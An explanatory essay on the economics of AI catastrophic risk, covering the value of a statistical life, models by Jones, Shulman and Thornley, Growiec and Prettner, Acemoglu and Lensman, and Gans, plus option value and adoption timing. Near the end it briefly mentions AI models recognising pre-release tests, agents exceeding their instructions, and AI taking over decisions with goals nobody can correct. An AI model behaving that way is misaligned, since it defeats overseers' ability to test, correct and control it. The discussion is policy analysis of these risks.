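Most of the loss in a catastrophe would be deaths, which analysts have to express in money to compare them with costs. They do this with the *value of a statistical life*, which comes from what people will pay for a slightly smaller risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. American agencies mostly infer it from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people directly. Shulman and Thornley cite a US Department of Transportation figure of $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

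Analysts can use the same figure to value lives lost because of a precaution. Suppose the $10 billion rule also delayed by one year a diagnostic system that would have saved 1,000 people in that time. At $10 million a life, the delay would add another $10 billion to the cost, and the break-even probability would double to 2%.

### How much to spend on making AI safer

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied these values to AI. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). If the danger lay within the next 10 to 20 years and spending could eliminate it, giving up 5–10% of income every year could be worthwhile. For comparison, Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to limit Covid-19, which posed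 a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

Spending probably cannot remove all of the danger, and Jones's model allows for this. Its baseline assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years and that people care only about their own lives. No amount of spending can remove half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest, lowering the total to 0.75%. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of GDP a year.

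Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was best in 65% of the runs, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 33% of the runs it was best to spend nothing, generally because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

These shares look too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person and lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch probably arises because Jones's equation compares one year of lost consumption with the safety gained from ten years of spending. If it included the cost of all ten years, with the other baseline values unchanged, spending would be worthwhile only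 once the risk reached about 2.4%. The simulations use the same equation, so 65% is probably too high as well.

Jones's conclusion could still be right for someone who thinks the risk is larger. With the cost corrected, a 5% risk would justify spending roughly 8% of GDP a year. In a survey that Jones cites, the median estimate among more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, although these estimates were not limited to the next decade. In slides from August 2025, Jones also made the more modest claim that spending about $100 billion, or a third of 1% of GDP, is straightforward to justify. That claim depends mostly on how much the first $100 billion would achieve.

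### A cheaper package

Shulman and Thornley argue for much smaller sums and do not need a model of the economy. They consider catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. They mainly use the philosopher Toby Ord's probability estimates for the next hundred years: 5% for a full-scale nuclear war, 3% for an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic and 10% for one from AI. An existential catastrophe is one that permanently destroys humanity's potential, as extinction would. Together these risks come to about 1.85% a decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

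They propose a package that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. Most of the money would go to biosecurity, including vaccines, protective equipment and a network to look for new pathogens in wastewater. AI safety research and governance would take up to $10 billion. They expect the whole package to lower the risk of a global catastrophe over that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

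A reduction of that size would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume the government pays everything at the start and the whole benefit arrives ten years later. Discounted at 7%, the benefit is still $646 billion, and about 80% of it goes to Americans already alive. The benefits are more than 20 times the cost with the department's main figure for the value of a life, a 3% discount rate and Shulman and Thornley's best guess of a 0.5-point reduction.

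On the harshest of these assumptions, the package breaks even if it has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The $10 billion for AI, taken alone, breaks even at a chance of about 1 in 65,000.

The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. This makes the number easier to think about, but it isn't evidence that the projects work. They assume about thirty times as much risk reduction per dollar as Jones does in the baseline. That difference matters more than the choice among the discount rates that agencies use, at least for a risk within the next decade.

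The first spending on AI safety may be unusually effective because so much of the easy work remains undone. Shulman and Thornley put worldwide spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year, but they rely on an estimate for 2020, and spending has surely grown since. Safety research may also fail, or help companies build more dangerous systems sooner. A government that does not know how well safety spending works has good reason to fund several approaches on a modest scale and check the results before it commits a percentage of GDP.

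### How much risk to accept for growth

Both calculations assume that somebody will build advanced AI. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Jones asked how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for the growth that AI might bring.

In the simple version of the model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society can stop using AI at any time and keep what it has gained. As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to further income, so at some point they should stop. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that point comes when they value a year of life at ten times a year's consumption. Americans now value it at about six times.

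How long society should use AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. With *log utility*, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society would then use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a total extinction risk of 33%. Economists often assume that extra money loses its value faster, and they measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for log utility. At a coefficient of 2, each doubling adds only half as much well-being as the one before, so well-being can never rise above a certain level. Society would stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a risk of 4%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, society should not use AI at all, even with log utility, though Jones calls these yearly risks "completely made up".

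A fuller version of the model does not need them. It calculates the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking to raise growth permanently from 2% to 10%. The limit is 35% when utility is close to logarithmic, 4.9% at a risk aversion of 2, and 1.9% at 3. (Jones's later slides summarise the results for 2 and 3 as "2% or less", which fits only the result for 3.) Even if AI made consumption infinite overnight, the limits at 2 and 3 would rise only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because people would still reach the ceiling on utility.

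If AI also halved the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the highest acceptable risk would rise a great deal, to 29% at a risk aversion of 2 and 26.5% at 3. Extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does, and to the person who dies it makes no difference whether the cause was cancer or AI. The economic case for taking a large risk with AI therefore depends much more on medical advances than on output.

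Jones acknowledges gaps in that case. The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and many people would disagree. It also leaves out the option of using AI later. If a few years of safety research could lower the risk, society might get most of the medical benefits with much less danger. Jones does not intend the results as forecasts or recommendations, according to Stanford GSB Insights (2024).

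Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar method and come out far more cautious. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity or permanently disempowers it. They build it from four probabilities: that AI able to outperform people at all economically valuable work arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over the most important decisions (*p*₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing (*p*₃), and that, if its goals are good at first, they later go wrong and nobody can correct them (*p*₄). The formula is

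*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

With even odds at every step, this comes to 19%. Growiec and Prettner do not estimate the true figure. They ask what immediate risk of extinction people should accept in return for growth of 30% a year instead of 1.75%. With a discount rate of 3% and a risk aversion of 1.5, the answer is 0.28%.

| Risk aversion | Jones: growth of 10% | Jones: growth of 10% and half the death rate | Growiec and Prettner: growth of 30% |
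| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 (log utility) | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | – | – | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | – |

The two models roughly agree for log utility but differ by a factor of more than 4,000 at a risk aversion of 2. Most of the gap comes from the value of being alive in each model. Jones sets the value of a year of life at six times yearly consumption, to match the values agencies use. Growiec and Prettner do not set this ratio directly, but their results are consistent with people already consuming about 47,000 times the bare minimum for survival. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, and people who valued life that highly would accept almost no risk to get richer. Using Jones's ratio in Growiec and Prettner's baseline, with everything else unchanged, would raise the acceptable risk from 0.28%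 to about 16%. The 0.28% figure is therefore poor evidence of how cautious a government should be if it values lives the way agencies now do.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with log utility, people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This is less drastic than it sounds, because consumption that grows by 30% a year would return to today's level within about eight years.

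### What future generations add

The main figures so far include few or none of the people who would live after the present generation. *Longtermists*, who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, think this leaves out most of what is at stake. One prominent argument of theirs is that the future could hold an enormous number of people, that their lives would probably be good, and that it is better for more good lives to exist. If so, extinction would be such a great loss that even a tiny reduction in its probability would justify almost any cost today.

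Shulman and Thornley, who are sympathetic to longtermism, think this argument could lead a democratic government to adopt policies that voters would not tolerate for long. The government might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, build sealed underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to pay for these measures.

They also think that such a government would not be much safer than one that followed ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The best projects for preventing extinction mostly pass the ordinary test, and each further project has less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halved the chance of spread would cut the total by half a percentage point. An early-warning system that then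 halved the chance of destruction would cut it by only another quarter of a point.

Shulman and Thornley think longtermism is still useful because it can persuade citizens to pay for projects that do little for people now alive, especially refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Cost-benefit analysis can include what people would pay for moral reasons. The US Department of Justice, for example, has considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each per year for humanity's long-term survival, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it.

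David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* makes a different objection to the longtermist argument. It shows that a higher risk of extinction doesn't always make reducing that risk more valuable. In the simplest model, every century of human life has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20%, humanity can expect to last about five centuries, so removing this century's risk saves a fifth of five centuries, or one century. If the risk is 1%, removing it saves a hundredth of a hundred centuries, which is again one century. In this model, making humanity completely safe for a hundred years is never worth more than one century of human life, because the risk returns in the next century.

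Reducing risk is worth more if each century is better than the last. If value grows with the square of time, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the present century. But the same proportional cut to a 0.2% risk is worth almost 50,000 times as much as the present century, so a higher estimate of the risk still lowers the value of safety work. Longtermists who hold both that the risk is high now and that reducing it is enormously valuable need to assume that humanity is passing through a short "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad does not think the evidence for this is good. *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* describes another paper by Thorstad, which argues that leading models also leave out morally relevant quantities and so exaggerate the value of reducing the risk.

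Thorstad's criticisms do little to weaken the case for protecting people alive now, because a century of human life is an enormous amount to save and includes all of those people.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

A more basic complaint is that these calculations put invented numbers through precise formulas. The p(doom) estimates that Growiec and Prettner collect range from less than 0.01% (Yann LeCun, an AI researcher) to more than 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development). An official who wants a particular answer can therefore easily find an expert whose estimate produces it.

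The break-even rule shows which decisions depend on the disputed estimate of the risk. Superforecasters put the risk at 0.38%. If that is the chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the decades, it is about 0.05% a decade. The $10 billion for AI in Shulman and Thornley's package would then pay for itself, on their harshest assumptions, if it removed about 3% of the risk. A $1 trillion programme would fail the same test even if it removed all of the risk. People who disagree widely about p(doom) can therefore agree on cheap measures, as long as they think the measures would do some good. Decisions about a long pause, or about spending on the scale of Jones's results, still depend on which estimate of p(doom) is used.

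For some dangers, analysts can also base their estimates on past events instead of guesses. Shulman and Thornley point out that pandemics about as damaging as Covid-19 have occurred roughly once a century, and that Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures they propose would cost. This justifies the measures without any forecast of an unprecedented disaster. There is no comparable historical record for loss of control over AI. Where people cannot agree on even a rough range for the probability, a government may need a method that doesn't require one.

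### Very small chances of very large losses

Expected value can also stop being useful when possible losses have no upper limit. Suppose that a $1 trillion loss has a 1% chance, and that each tenfold larger loss is a tenth as likely. Losses of each size then add the same $10 billion to the expected loss. Since there is no largest size, the total is infinite, and by this measure no precaution is too expensive.

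In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman proved a more general result, the *dismal theorem*. When people have only limited data about a danger, they can't be sure how variable it is, so they must assign some probability to outcomes far worse than any on record. If this probability shrinks slowly enough as the outcomes get worse, and if the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as people approach having nothing, society should pay an unlimited amount to protect itself.

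In practice there is a limit to what people can lose. At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans come to $3,300 trillion. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing them all is an expected loss of $3.3 million, which could justify funding a research project but not shutting down an industry. The theorem still shows that an analyst's answer may depend heavily on where the limit is. Analysts should state the limit they use and check whether a lower one would change the decision.

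Very small probabilities are also a problem because they can support opposite policies. A ban on some line of AI research has a tiny chance of preventing extinction and a tiny chance of blocking a discovery that would have prevented it. Thorstad notes the worry that decision-makers who take such chances seriously will become fanatical, letting remote possibilities of vast gains override everything else. This is a good reason to distrust an argument that depends on a one-in-a-trillion chance. It is a weaker objection to Shulman and Thornley's argument, which starts from a danger about ten times as likely to kill an American as a car accident and counts only American lives.

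### Harms that are already happening

Cost-benefit analysis gives a disaster no extra weight for being large, which helps answer another worry, that a government preoccupied with extinction will neglect people whom AI already harms, such as victims of fraud. A certain loss of $10 billion a year counts the same as a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 trillion, and the money should go to the present harm if it is cheaper to reduce. Some measures reduce both. If the $10 billion rule also prevented $4 billion of fraud a year, its net cost would be $6 billion, and the break-even probability for the catastrophe would fall from 1% to 0.6%.

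The method handles differences between people less well. Poor people can pay less to avoid a risk, so an analyst who used each country's willingness to pay would value a death in Malawi much less than one in Switzerland. A total also doesn't show who loses. A safety review could easily pass the test even if most of the losses fell on patients waiting for a new treatment.

People may also reasonably want different amounts of risk. Jones points out that people with low incomes have more to gain from growth, so they may accept risks from AI that richer people would refuse. But Growiec and Prettner think the decision will probably fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, who seem unusually willing to take the risk on everyone's behalf.

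## When it pays to wait for more information

A government can use the break-even rule to judge whether a measure is worth its cost today, but not whether acting today is better than waiting a year, when officials may know more. Suppose officials think the yearly risk in the earlier example is equally likely to be 3% or 0.2%, and expect to find out which within a year. The average is 1.6%, above the break-even probability of 1%, so this year the $10 billion rule would prevent an expected loss of $16 billion. The government should adopt the rule now if it can drop it for free on learning that the risk is only 0.2%.

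The answer can change if the rule also requires one-time spending, say on testing facilities with no other use. If the government waits a year, it gives up $6 billion of expected net benefit but has a 50% chance of never needing the facilities. Without discounting, waiting is better if the facilities cost more than $12 billion.

### Option value

The idea of option value, the worth of keeping a choice open, comes from two 1974 papers about the loss of natural land. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considers the development of land whose future value in its natural state is uncertain. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* uses the case of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis replaces an uncertain future value with its average, so a planner who uses it will take irreversible steps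 too often, even if the planner doesn't mind risk.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the reasoning with the example of a forest that its owner could clear for farming. With made-up numbers, clearing the forest now yields 20 in this period and 120 in the next, for a total of 140. Keeping it yields 10 now and then either 200 or 20, with equal chances, depending on whether biologists find something valuable there. Keeping it therefore yields a total of 120 on average, so clearing looks better.

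The owner can also keep the forest for one period, see what the biologists find, and then decide. If the forest is worth 200, the owner keeps it. If it is worth 20, the owner clears it and still gets 120 from farming. Waiting is therefore worth 10 plus the average of 200 and 120, or 170. The option value is the extra 30 compared with clearing the forest now. (Environmental and investment economists define the term a little differently, which is the subject of Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013), but the owner's decision depends only on this net gain.)

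The gain from waiting comes entirely from learning. If the biologists never reported, the owner who waited would clear the forest anyway and end up with 130, 10 less than from clearing it at once. As the OECD chapter stresses, delay achieves nothing unless it can reduce ignorance. A government that delays an AI system therefore needs someone to study it in the meantime.

### Lasting harm and unrecoverable costs

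Unlike the forest owner, who faces only one irreversible step, a regulator usually faces two, as Pindyck (1998) explains in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. Environmental damage may be permanent, which is a reason to act early. But a rule also imposes *sunk costs*, such as the money power stations spend on filters to comply, which nobody can recover if the rule is later dropped. That is a reason to wait. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both effects, so it can recommend a rule too soon or too late.

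*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives a simple numerical example of the conflict. A government can stop a pollutant for $2 billion, which it can't recover. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of damage a year. In ten years, everyone will learn whether the lasting figure is $10 or $30, which are equally likely. Stopping the pollution now would prevent damage with a present value of $2.5 billion, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test by $500 million.

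Waiting ten years does slightly better. It saves $1.33 billion in expected costs, since the government would pay later and might never have to pay, while the extra pollution costs $1.24 billion. The $87 million difference is small enough that modest changes to the assumptions reverse the result.

| Assumptions | Better choice | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | Wait ten years | $87 million |
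| Pollution disappears half as fast | Act now | $162 million |
| Government can cancel the rule and recover 90% of its cost | Act now | $98 million |
| Damage will be $0 or $40 a ton, not $10 or $30 | Wait ten years | $506 million |

Surprisingly, the worse possible outcome in the last row makes waiting more attractive. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". If the damage turns out to be $40, the government adopts the rule whether or not it has waited. Waiting helps only if the damage turns out to be low, because the government has then avoided paying for a rule it would regret. It would regret the rule more if the pollution did less damage.

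In another of Pindyck's examples, the government can act at any time and the damage per ton keeps fluctuating. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend acting once the damage reached $16 a ton. With typical swings of 20% a year, the government should wait until the damage reaches $32. The damage is currently $20, so the government should wait even though the benefits of acting already exceed the costs by a quarter.

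These results apply to a harm that builds up gradually and that a government can still mostly prevent after ten years, not to a sudden catastrophe. Climate policy involves the same two irreversibilities. According to *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003), early action gains option value if society might later wish it could undo the warming, while the inability to recover investment in cutting emissions favors waiting.

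AI policy measures differ greatly in their sunk costs. Incident reporting and model tests have few, so there is little reason to delay them. A licensing system that requires companies to redesign their products is harder to abandon. Model releases also differ in how easily they can be reversed. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but cannot recall published weights.

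Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. The death of a patient while regulators review a diagnostic system is as irreversible as a death in an AI accident. Knowing that a harm is irreversible is therefore not enough to decide whether to wait. A government also needs to know how much a mistake would cost to repair and how long the repair would take.

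### Acemoglu and Lensman's model of gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model how fast an economy should adopt a technology such as AI. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after it was clear that students were learning less.

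Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If it is, it has a fixed chance of arriving each year, so every quiet year is mildly good news. Imagine 100 possible worlds, in 20 of which a disaster is on its way and takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years it will have struck in about 13 of them. That leaves 87 quiet worlds, of which about 7 still have a disaster coming, so the chance has fallen from 20% to 8.4%. In symbols, the belief *μ* that there will be a disaster changes at the rate

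d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*),

where *λ* is the yearly arrival rate, 0.05 in this case. The belief falls whether or not anyone uses the technology. This is *learning by waiting*.

A sector should switch once the extra output is worth more than the risk of getting stuck. If both technologies suit every sector equally well, the condition is

*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*d* − 1)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

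The left side is the extra output this year from using the new technology, which produces *Q*ₙ, instead of the old one, which produces *Q*ₒ. On the right, *μλ* is the chance that a disaster arrives this year, and *η* is the chance that the sector then cannot switch back. The bracket contains what a stuck sector loses each year from then on, which is the old technology's output plus damage of *d* times the new output, minus the new output. Dividing by the discount rate *ρ* minus a growth rate *g* converts this growing yearly loss into its value today.

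To illustrate the result, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of disaster. They chose twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts to include lesser harms as well. If a disaster is coming, they assume it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back, and the yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4%. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The new one improves by either 2.6% or 3.8%, based on a forecast of what AI and other automation will add to American growth.

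With these numbers, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Solving the condition for individual sectors shows that the adoption path is uneven.

| Sectors that should have switched | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first | Year 18 | Year 9 |
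| Half | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All | Year 43 | Year 59 |

In both cases, most sectors switch late, when society is fairly sure that there will be no disaster. Its belief that there will be one has to fall to about 3% before the last sector switches in the slower case, and to 1.3% in the faster one.

Some of the delay has little to do with danger. The new technology starts out no better than the old, and after 20 years the slower-improving version is only 13% better, so a sector loses little by waiting. AI, however, already outperforms older methods at many tasks. If the new technology began 30% better, with everything else unchanged, the first sectors should switch at once. Full adoption would then take 33 years in the slower case, but still 57 years in the faster one.

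### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why society should take longer to adopt a technology that improves faster. First, they assume that the damage from misuse grows as fast as the technology itself. AI that writes better, for instance, also produces more convincing disinformation. Second, faster growth puts more of the technology's total value in the distant future, so delaying adoption by a few years gives up a smaller share of it.

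At a 4% discount rate, a net loss that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6% annually is equivalent to losing $71 today. If it grows by 3.8%, it is equivalent to losing $500. A stuck sector therefore loses about seven times as much when the loss grows faster, so the government should be much surer of safety before it lets that sector switch.

This result is fragile because it depends on a growth rate just below the discount rate. With a discount rate of 5% instead of 4%, and the other numbers unchanged, full adoption would take about 36 years in the slower case and 32 in the faster one, so the paradox disappears. Acemoglu and Lensman also prove that faster growth should speed up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. If growth exceeds the discount rate, the technology's value becomes infinite, so the model can't be used for the growth rates of 10% and 30% considered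 by Jones and by Growiec and Prettner.

The model also favours caution by assuming that the new technology improves at the same rate however few sectors use it. But customers pay for much of AI's development, so slower adoption could also slow improvement and sacrifice more benefits than the model shows. Slower improvement might reduce the danger too. Keeping AI out of hospitals and schools does not by itself address the risk from a dangerous model inside a developer's own laboratory. Limits on the speed of development would address that risk more directly.

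### A tax on use, or a sandbox

Companies left alone would adopt the new technology too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman calculate a tax that would correct this, which companies would pay for using the technology before any disaster:

*τ* = *μλη*(*d* − *γ*)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ).

Here *γ* is the damage the company itself bears, again as a multiple of output. One example is a sector where the damage to society would be four times output and the company would bear half of it. If the technology improves by 2.6% a year, the tax starts at 71% of the sector's output from it and falls to 30% after 20 years without such damage. If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, the tax starts at 500%, which amounts to a ban.

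In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrative cases, companies bear the square root of the social damage. Without the tax, full adoption would then come after about 30 or 40 years instead of 43 or 59.

The right tax on adopting AI differs by sector, and a government may not know enough to set hundreds of rates. A single rate delays every company, but it cannot change which companies adopt AI first, and those may be ones that should wait. For example, disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but still profitable for a social media platform, so the platform would adopt AI early at almost any uniform rate.

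Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox" for such cases, in which sectors where the possible damage is low may use the technology freely and the others must wait until a set date. (The term more often means a place where companies try out products under supervision.) Regulators would only need to rank sectors roughly by danger. Acemoglu and Lensman compare this approach to the European Union's AI Act, which puts stricter rules on "high risk" uses, and they recommend revising such rules as AI improves and society learns more.

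### When harms appear only through use

The case for delay depends heavily on the assumption that society learns at the same speed whether or not it uses the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, instead assumes *learning by doing*, in which people discover harms only by using AI. Delay then postpones this discovery as well as the benefits, so a government should often want faster adoption, especially if it can reverse adoption later.

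A small example illustrates the disagreement. In the first of two periods, the government decides what share *x* of AI's possible uses to allow. Full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period. AI has a 25% chance of being harmful, in which case full use also does damage of 3 in each period. A gain in the second period counts for 0.9 as much as one in the first. On average, full use for one period is worth 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.25, so a government that could learn nothing would allow full use in both periods, for a total value of 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475.

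Learning can improve on this. If AI is harmful and the government finds out in time, it avoids a net loss of 2 in the second period. That possibility is worth up to 0.25 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.45 at the start. How much of the 0.45 the government obtains depends on the chance of detecting the harm and on how much use it can still prevent. Altogether, the expected value is

0.225 + 0.25*x* + 0.45 × (chance of detection) × (share of use it can still prevent).

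With learning by doing, the chance of detection is *x*, because wider use reveals more. If the government can also reverse adoption, it can still prevent all use in the second period. The value is then 0.225 + 0.25*x* + 0.45*x*, which rises with *x*, so full use is best, with a value of 0.925.

Suppose that nobody can undo adoption. A discovery then helps only with the share 1 − *x* that has not yet adopted AI, so the value is 0.225 + 0.25*x* + 0.45*x*(1 − *x*). It is highest at *x* = 0.70/0.90, or about 78%. Adoption beyond that point would reveal more about the harm but leave the government less able to reduce it.

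If adoption is irreversible and researchers learn by waiting, they might have a 60% chance of detecting the harm however many people use AI. The value then becomes 0.225 + 0.25*x* + 0.27(1 − *x*), or 0.495 − 0.02*x*. This falls as *x* rises, so the government should allow no adoption in the first period.

| How the government learns | Can it reverse adoption? | Best share of use in the first period | Expected value |
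| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By doing | Yes | 100% | 0.925 |
| By doing | No | 78% | 0.497 |
| By waiting (60% detection) | Yes | 100% | 0.745 |
| By waiting (60% detection) | No | 0% | 0.495 |

The advice changes from full use to none, but in the last case full use would be worth 0.475, only 0.02 less than waiting, and it would be the better choice if the chance of detection were below about 56%. Being able to reverse adoption matters far more, adding 0.43 to the value with learning by doing and 0.25 with learning by waiting. In this example, a government would gain much more by making sure that hospitals and banks can go back to their old systems than by finding the ideal pace of adoption.

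Mistaking one kind of learning for the other can also greatly reduce the value. If adoption is irreversible and the government allows none because it expects laboratories to find a harm that only use would reveal, the value drops from 0.497 to 0.225. If it makes the opposite mistake and allows 78% when laboratories could have found the harm, the value drops only from 0.495 to 0.479.

That comparison depends on the damage in the example being modest. If the damage were 5 instead of 3, the government should allow no use at first in either irreversible case. It should still allow full use if harms appear only through use and it can reverse adoption.

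For reversible adoption with learning by doing, the general rule is to allow full use if the chance of harm is below (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*), where *b* is the benefit, *d* the damage and *δ* the discount factor. In the example the limit is 49%, compared with 33% for a government that cannot learn. (Gans's January 2024 draft misprints this formula with a minus sign, which would raise the limit to 90%. It also misprints the formula for irreversible adoption, and the printed version gives 100% instead of 78%.)

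The limit falls quickly as the possible damage grows. When the damage would be 100 times the benefit, the limit is just under 2%, compared with 1% for a government that cannot learn. Learning by doing is therefore a much weaker argument for accepting a possible catastrophe than for accepting an ordinary product risk. It is no argument for accepting a risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to use what the first period revealed.

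Real governments learn in both ways. If the two methods work independently in the irreversible example, the best share of use in the first period is 44%, with a value of 0.531. This supports limited release alongside laboratory research. Governments can also get the benefits sooner by preparing to limit the damage. If better cyber-defences and support for displaced workers cut the damage from 3 to 2, full use would be best in all four cases. But Gans notes that such preparation also makes learning less valuable, because there is less harm to avoid.

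In a related paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans considers what the government should do once it accepts that harms appear only through use. Making companies pay for harm after it happens often works better than restricting them in advance, because they will take the risk into account from the start if they expect to pay. This is plausible for a faulty hiring tool, but much less so for a disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible, because a company cannot pay out more than it has.

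### Which risks officials can study before release

The choice between the two kinds of learning depends on the type of harm. According to Gans, laboratory learning works when a product behaves in the world much as it did in the test, as with drugs and building materials. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A school trial might show that a chatbot makes homework easier to fake, but not how teachers will change their assignments over several years. A new social media algorithm can look harmless in a short test and still change people's behaviour once millions use it.

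The case for testing before release is strong when a model might help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Specialists can run controlled tests of how much it helps with a dangerous task, while learning from use would mean waiting for an attack. If no attack happens in the first year after release, that is also poor evidence of safety, because a capable attacker may need longer than that to prepare.

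Laboratory tests and early release to defenders are both informative about cyberattacks. Testers can check whether a model finds and exploits software flaws. Whether attackers or defenders gain more from this ability depends on how fast companies repair those flaws, which nobody can fully observe in a laboratory. A developer could release the model to defenders first, which would show how well they use it and give them time to make repairs.

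Job losses from AI mostly become visible once it is in use. Economists can list the tasks that AI could perform, but wages and hiring depend on how employers and customers respond. Policymakers would learn little about this from a general delay, while adoption in some industries or regions would give them data. The same is true of AI-assisted fraud and changes in how children learn, though schools can return to old teaching methods more easily than laid-off workers can return to old careers.

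Neither testing before release nor observing everyday use is well suited to assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Tests before release are less reliable if the model can recognise them, as Bengio and colleagues warn. Everyday use reveals smaller failures, such as agents that exceed their instructions, but these may not predict how a far more capable system would behave, and the first clear evidence could be a catastrophe. Researchers learn little by waiting when the systems they most need to study don't yet exist. The best time to wait may therefore be after a developer has trained a powerful model and before it deploys the model widely, provided the developer can keep the model contained.

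Laboratory tests and market experience may not help governments assess some harms. Gans doubts that either can show much about whether AI will concentrate economic and political power, and thinks such a problem calls for changes to institutions instead.

A country that adopts AI quickly produces evidence about harms that every other country can use, as Gans observes, so each has some reason to let others go first. The same applies to laboratory research, which one country pays for but which helps everyone. Governments acting separately will therefore probably learn too little from either adoption or research.

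### Twenty years of learning, and models that change in months

The 20-year average wait in Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration fits AI poorly. With their numbers, a year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one only from 20% to 19.2%. Over that year, the length of task that leading models can complete would grow eightfold if it kept doubling every four months, as in METR's original measurements. Society would have learned mostly about systems that developers had already replaced.

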